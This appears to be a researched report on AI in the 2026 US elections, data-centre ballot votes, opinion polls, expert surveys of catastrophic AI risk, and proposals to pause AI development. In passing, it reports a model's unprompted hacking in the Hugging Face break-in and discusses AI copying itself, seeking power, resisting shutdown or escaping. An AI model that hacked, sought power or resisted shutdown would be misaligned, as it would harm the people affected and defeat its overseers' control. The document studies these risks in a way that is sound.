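After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided contested races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

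### November's results

Democrats won control of Congress. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. (White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million.) Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

The other results below come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative pro-AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance wants stricter rules.

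| Race | AI group and spending | Its side in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8m for the Republican | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1m for the Republican | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for the Republican | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Lost |
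| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican in her primary | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against the same Republican | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican | Won |

The Republican lost every one of these races, so the swing to the Democrats explains the results in the table at least as well as anything to do with AI. Public First called the night "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Republican it backed in Alabama also lost. Other big spenders did badly too. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Elon Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost his own race. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't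 working.

### The votes on data centres

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. In Piqua, Ohio, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta.

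The data center measures ranged from outright bans to advice for local officials. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) lists reasons for opposition that have little to do with superintelligence, including energy costs, pollution, water, noise and the loss of farmland.

More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). The votes were therefore mostly in places where opponents had already organised, so the result of 40 out of 41 exaggerates how one-sided a national vote would be.

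Some winners of statewide races had also campaigned against data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. But in September Abbott had himself told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. Ruddock (2026) also warns in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that such victories rarely depend on a single issue. Voters were also angry about prices and corruption. The results could still matter to AI companies, because Goldman Sachs thinks the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

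### What the polls show

National polls also find strong opposition to data centres, though the numbers depend on the question. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in theirs. But in a POLITICO poll of more than 2,000 people, reported by E&E News, many respondents would accept a local data centre even if it raised their electricity bills a little. Many also admitted knowing little about the subject, and their views shifted noticeably.

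Americans are wary of AI itself too. In an NBC poll in March 2026, 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. Pew put a similar question to people in 25 countries that year, and in the median country 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Pew asked about AI in daily life, which includes chatbots and faked videos, so these answers don't measure fear of extinction.

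Large majorities also want regulation. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Of those adults, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants to keep America ahead of China and had no obvious reason to favor that result.

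The evidence that Americans support a pause is weaker. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, just before it published its statement on superintelligence. In the survey, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and the 64% combines people who would eventually allow superhuman AI with people who never would. The survey is stronger evidence that Americans want proof of safety first than that they would accept the drawbacks of a halt.

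Polls differ on how much voters care about AI. According to Rogelberg, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI came 29th, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue. But in the November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Both findings can be right, because a voter can call many issues a major factor but rank only one first. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone worried only about electricity bills could say yes. The ranking dates from June or earlier, before the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

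Fortune (2026) found that the AI and crypto super PACs' advertisements in the Illinois primaries that March only occasionally alluded to their industries. Most of the advertisements contained promises to fight Donald Trump.

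## How probable catastrophe is and why experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%. The figures come from a page kept by PauseAI.

### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

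Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. "Doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and there is no standard method for calculating the probability of any of them. Some people give a figure for this century and others for all time. MIRI's estimate of over 90% assumes that governments don't respond aggressively, while other people's estimates include whatever response they expect.

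Two people can also give very different figures while agreeing about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it, has a 40% chance of having dangerous goals. They give an AI with such goals a 50% chance of taking control, and they think humanity has a 50% chance of dying out if it does. They agree, then, that building superhuman AI carries a 10% risk of extinction (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). But Anna thinks it has a 90% chance of arriving this century and Ben thinks it has a 10% chance, so Anna's p(doom) for the century is 9% and Ben's is 1%.

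A breakthrough in alignment would lower both figures but leave Anna's nine times as high as Ben's. Only evidence about how fast AI is improving could bring the two figures closer. Anna could also truthfully answer 9%, 10%, 18% or 20%, depending on whether she was asked about extinction or takeover and whether the question assumed superhuman AI.

A single probability doesn't show how much the person giving it knows, either. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, depending on how many of those three sides have one. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind, and recommends methods that report both ends of the range. That seems sensible, but the main surveys have asked for a single number.

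### The survey of 2,778 researchers

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals the year before. They were 15% of those contacted, a normal response rate for such a large survey, but people with strong views about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

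One group of researchers was asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. A second group, asked the same question with a limit of 100 years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. A third group, asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

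The third group's answers should have been no higher than the first group's, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large between groups of this size. The third group probably gave higher answers because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

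Wording affected dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. In a related study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events.

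The 5% is therefore a poor measurement of the danger, but it is better evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the danger. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. About 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. They disagreed about speed, with 35% most optimistic about slower progress and 38% about faster progress.

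### Domain experts and skilled forecasters

AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate on questions about the next year or two. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

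Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for concern. The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results. A peer-reviewed version followed, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the study can help explain the two views but can't show how common either is.

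For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs for moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

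The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate had little to do with even that small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100.

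Each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Both also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. So these groups didn't disagree in the way Anna and Ben do, or at least not about AI of that kind.

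The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. The groups were closer on the risk over the next thousand years. The concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

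Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's estimates the most. Participants and staff proposed about 250. The question that would reduce disagreement the most was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

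### How earlier forecasts turned out

If one side had been much better at predicting AI so far, that would be a reason to trust it about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. On four AI questions, including whether a system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters.

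But the experts did worse on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would do better on AI questions than on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

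AI researchers also expected progress to be slower than it was.

| Milestone | Forecast by | Date forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Domain experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Proofs publishable in top mathematics journals | AI researchers, 2023 | About 2045 | By May 2026 |
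| A famous unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers, 2023 | About 2050 | November 2026 |

The May 2026 result, reported by The Decoder, was an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The November result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics makes AI look more capable than it is in other fields, because computers can check proofs and a system can practise without a laboratory. The same researchers thought it would take 17 years for AI to install the wiring in a new house, and AI does not seem to have done so yet. Still, errors of about 20 years are large even for forecasts with wide margins.

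*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the standing panel, LEAP, that the institute has surveyed since 2025. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so the panel is much broader than the AI Impacts sample.

In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks at that reliability until 2030. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a person a day, though not necessarily 80% of the time.

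In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. Yet 70% of the superforecasters expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. So expecting AGI soon doesn't necessarily make people expect disaster, and faster progress alone may not settle the argument.

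### Why do informed people still disagree?

People who fear AI are more likely to go to talks about it, take jobs in AI safety and recommend each other for studies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, while researchers surveyed earlier by AI Impacts had given 16.2% in answer to a similar question. Slightly different wording and improvements in AI between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but so may the fact that the audience had chosen to attend.

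Selection works in the other direction among people who build AI, including Anthropic's staff, so neither group's average is neutral. It explains why concerned people cluster in some places and sceptics in others, but not why anyone reached either view.

A second explanation is that many experts are unfamiliar with the pessimists' arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal would lead a system to seek resources and resist being switched off. The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 55% of AI researchers said that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

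Field's result could mean that learning about the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people read more about them. The institute's eight-week study is a better test, because the sceptics had to learn the arguments and still hardly changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain why some machine learning researchers have never thought much about extinction, but it doesn't explain why informed sceptics remain unconvinced.

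The two sides also start from different assumptions about what happens by default. A concerned participant in the study said that sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list everything that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five items, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned people's method gives a 3% chance of survival. Sceptics defend their starting point by saying that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. Concerned people point to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

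This seems the best explanation of the four because it fits what the participants wrote and survived weeks of argument. It also affects what each side accepts as evidence. Concerned participants were willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see the dangerous behaviour happen. *Why They Disagree*, a study of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, also traces the dispute to beliefs about causes, especially about whether designers can determine how a complex system will behave. People who see AI as a normal technology tend to think designers can.

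Self-interest must also explain some of the disagreement. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to believe the danger is manageable, and a safety researcher has a reason to believe the work is necessary. But the AI researchers who gave a median of 5% mostly earn their living from AI progress, so self-interest should have lowered their estimate. The superforecasters had no obvious stake in the answer, and the institute paid them by the hour whatever they concluded. Their final estimate was still more than 100 times lower than the concerned group's.

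### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely various events were by 2030, and how high they would put the risk if each one happened. The table gives each group's median answers. At the start of the study, the concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
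|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly model that sought power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
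| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Sceptics would become more worried if AI did something harmful that pessimists had predicted, though even two disasters would raise their median estimate only to 1.3%. Progress on alignment research would reassure the concerned group but make no difference to the sceptics, who weren't relying on it.

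These answers are shaky. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group said that two AI disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour, they said 17%, which was below their starting estimate. One possible reason is that a disaster would be evidence that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting.

Only the mathematics question seems to have an answer so far. The Riemann hypothesis was on the list. Both groups thought success unlikely, but the sceptics' forecast of 20% was better than the concerned group's 10%. One question is too few to show who forecasts better, and this one was never likely to bring the groups closer to agreement.

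It is unclear how the question about disabling a model should be resolved. Under the question's rules, unprompted hacking counts as power-seeking, and OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but a temporary stop may not count as trying to disable the system. If it does, the concerned group's forecast of 30% was much more accurate than the sceptics' 5%.

The five alignment researchers include Nate Soares, who still expects extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI, and Paul Christiano, who has become more pessimistic. The answer would be yes only if the other three all halved their estimates by 2030. If the answer is no, the concerned group's median would rise to about 32% and the sceptics' would stay the same, widening the gap.

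The concerned group gave AI a 33% chance of beating a team of superforecasters in 2030, and the sceptics gave it 19%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still outperform individual bots. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) rejects the idea that superforecasters are "bullish" about AI overtaking them, but the company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

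No evaluator seems to have announced the finding about copying, resources and shutdown that would most reduce the disagreement. The Hugging Face break-in didn't show that agents can keep themselves running against their developer's wishes. If nobody has shown that by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant expects to lower their estimate only from 25% to about 23%.

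## Would slowing down reduce the danger

People who disagree about how likely catastrophe is could still agree to slow AI down, if a delay made AI much safer and had only minor downsides. Whether it would meet both conditions depends on who stops, for how long, and what they do with the time.

| Proposal | Who stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | One company or country | A rival catches up |
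| Conditional pause | Any developer whose model fails a safety test | The developer fixes the fault |
| Treaty limiting computing power | Every country that joins, with pressure on the rest | The members agree that it is safe to continue |
| Ban on superintelligence | Everyone working towards superintelligence | Scientists and the public are satisfied, or nothing |

The last two overlap, because a limit on computing power is one way to enforce a ban.

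A company can pause on its own, but not for long. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes an estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Smaller steps would gain much less time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled the two that Anthropic announced in November. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that putting off pretraining for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this wait at 60 to 90 days, which would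 delay full automation by about two months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that Anthropic's steps are useful mainly as practice.

A conditional pause delays development only if a test finds a problem, so it depends on good tests. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a given test 20% of the time, so it would pass four tests out of five. Repeated testing still helps in his model because it catches the worst systems, but it can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

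### How MIRI's draft treaty would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other countries. The coalition would regulate training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
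- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another like it. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. To find chips already sold, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Owners would have to keep a cluster in a monitored facility if it was more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips.

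The 16-chip limit makes sense arithmetically. An H100 performs very roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one.

But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, cutting the number of operations needed to about a third each year. At that rate the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough to check on through interviews and whistleblowers. This ban is the most intrusive part of the treaty and probably the hardest to verify, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a data centre.

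Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. Members could escalate to disrupting a project in other ways, which Scher and colleagues don't specify exactly. The halt could last decades. It would end when researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

The draft treaty dates from November 2025, and its limits on training may no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues warn that if existing models could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By Amodei's account, models have been doing much of that work since about the summer of 2026.

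*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that superintelligence would kill everyone, but give much less support for their claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent this and that governments must adopt one now.

### What people would do with the time

Delay reduces the danger only if people use the extra time. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical abilities could "greatly reduce the risk". Researchers could spend that time studying deception and cheating in today's models. Legislators would have time to write rules, and the public could decide whether it wanted the technology at all. Lifland thinks a year or two is far too short and that getting the risk very low would take many years.

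They also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would wait until developers have a system that matches people, then pause before deploying it widely, because safety researchers learn most from studying the system itself. MIRI would stop well before that, because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and a dangerous model could escape or be stolen while researchers studied it. Bostrom is probably right that a month of research achieves most once such a system exists, but his plan requires developers to recognise when they have reached that point and be willing to stop when the rewards for continuing are greatest.

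### Four objections

A more reckless rival might overtake whoever stops. This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, but a weaker one against a short pause by a company with a clear lead, and it doesn't apply to a treaty that every serious competitor obeys. Because of this risk, Amodei says democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China. Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research immediately, partly to show China they are serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail.

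A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, the first company to resume could train a far more powerful model in one step, and society would have had no practice with the models in between. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban the research but let chips accumulate. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. Scrapping the chips and the factories would give everyone else perhaps a decade's warning, but it would also take away the AI services people already use.

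Whoever enforces a halt would gain a lot of power, because they would know where the computers were and what the researchers were working on. Bostrom fears that this power could lead to a worldwide tyranny or make the halt permanent. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That is a fair answer to someone who expects alignment to succeed, but MIRI itself thinks it would fail. The better reply is that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research without having become tyrannies, though AI chips have many more civilian uses than enriched uranium does.

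The last objection is that people will die waiting for cures that AI would have found. Pointing out that extinction is worse isn't enough to dismiss this, because a delay would certainly lead to those deaths but might not prevent extinction.

### The price of a year

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that safe superhuman AI would prevent all these deaths. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, while each percentage point off the risk of extinction saves 82 million on average. For people now alive, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.73 points, for example from 10% to 9.27%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because AI might have killed some of the 60 million anyway.)

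The result changes a great deal with what AI can do and who counts.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| Life-years count, and lifespans stay normal | 0.37 points |
| Life-years count, and everyone who survives gets 1,400 years | 0.73 points |
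| A trillion future people also count | 0.006 points |

The fourth row assumes that someone who dies this year loses 20 years of life on average, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Delay does less harm in that case because the old have less to lose than the young. If AI could make everyone young again, an 80-year-old would lose as much by dying as a child would, and this advantage of delay would disappear.

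Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, but the reduction can't exceed the starting risk. To be worthwhile for people now alive, the delay would have to remove 0.73 percentage points. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study ended with a median risk estimate of 20%, so a year would have to remove about one twenty-seventh of the risk, which seems achievable. With the AI researchers' median of 5%, it would have to remove about a seventh. With the sceptics' 0.12%, no delay could remove enough. If a trillion future people also count, though, even the sceptics should accept a year's delay that removed a twentieth of the risk.

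Counting future people doesn't justify delaying AI forever, because other disasters could cause extinction in the meantime. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year, and safe AI would prevent it, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed these two risks and was surprised at how easily it could be rational to deploy AI with a few per cent risk of catastrophe.

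Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people die every day. If success would raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching, provided the risk of extinction is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

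Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with, because most people who want a pause would eventually let developers continue. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best length of delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of extinction today, r is how fast safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months.

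The eight-month answer depends heavily on m₀, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, as if people with an average of 40 years left died at a constant rate. The actual rate is 0.73%, because most people are still far from old age. With that figure, the same formula gives almost 12 years. This is a little too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but eight months is much too short.

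Bostrom's fuller models include rapid safety progress once the system exists and a preference for benefits that come sooner. If mortality falls sharply before the launch in these models, the best pause becomes only moderately longer. His advice to pause for months or a few years therefore depends more on those two assumptions than on the death rate. He also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he left out the question of how to minimise existential risk and might never get to it, though that question is most of the problem for anyone who cares about future generations.

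### Would China agree?

Amodei wrote in January that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every democracy stopped. By September his own plan included coordination with China.

Xi Jinping visited the White House that month. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatened humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

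They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

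A hotline and an unwritten promise fall far short of a limit on training. Still, China is clearly willing to discuss the subject, while the American president publicly rejected international rules in November. Chinese officials have also been fairly consistent. China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for human control of AI in October 2023, and in November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

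China gives up little by making such statements, though. The country that's behind gains from slowing down the leader, and Xi hasn't publicly offered to limit Chinese training. Talks can also collapse over something unrelated, as in July 2024, when China suspended nuclear arms-control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

Rivals have made agreements about dangerous technology before, with mixed results:

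- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states to nine, when President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.
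- Washington and Moscow destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, and each side's inspectors checked. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.
- Biologists voluntarily stopped some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year.
- A Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, despite a broad consensus against it. China sent him to prison.

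Enemies can keep an agreement for decades if they can check on each other, but some will cheat if they can't. Large data centres are like missiles and uranium plants because they are expensive and hard to hide. Research on algorithms is more like research on biological weapons, which a small group can do in an ordinary building. MIRI's treaty has to control both data centres and algorithms, so the nuclear precedents support its limits on chips much better than its limits on research.

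A single violation could also do more harm than it did with nuclear weapons. The world survived North Korea's bomb, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, one successful violation would be enough to kill everyone. A treaty that only delayed that outcome by ten years would still be valuable if researchers used the time well.

### What company leaders would accept

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI developers endorsed slower progress, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published his essay in the morning. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

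None of these statements was an offer to stop. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and he uses the word pacing to mean giving developers enough time to make each model safe. He wants governments to help companies coordinate, partly because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without that help. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman's OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and, like Anthropic, has promised to admit embedded evaluators. Musk stated no conditions in his reply. Hassabis comes closest to accepting a pause, since PauseAI says he has agreed to one in principle if everyone else stops too.

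*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who include OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, want governments to have the option of slowing down, but don't say when to use it.

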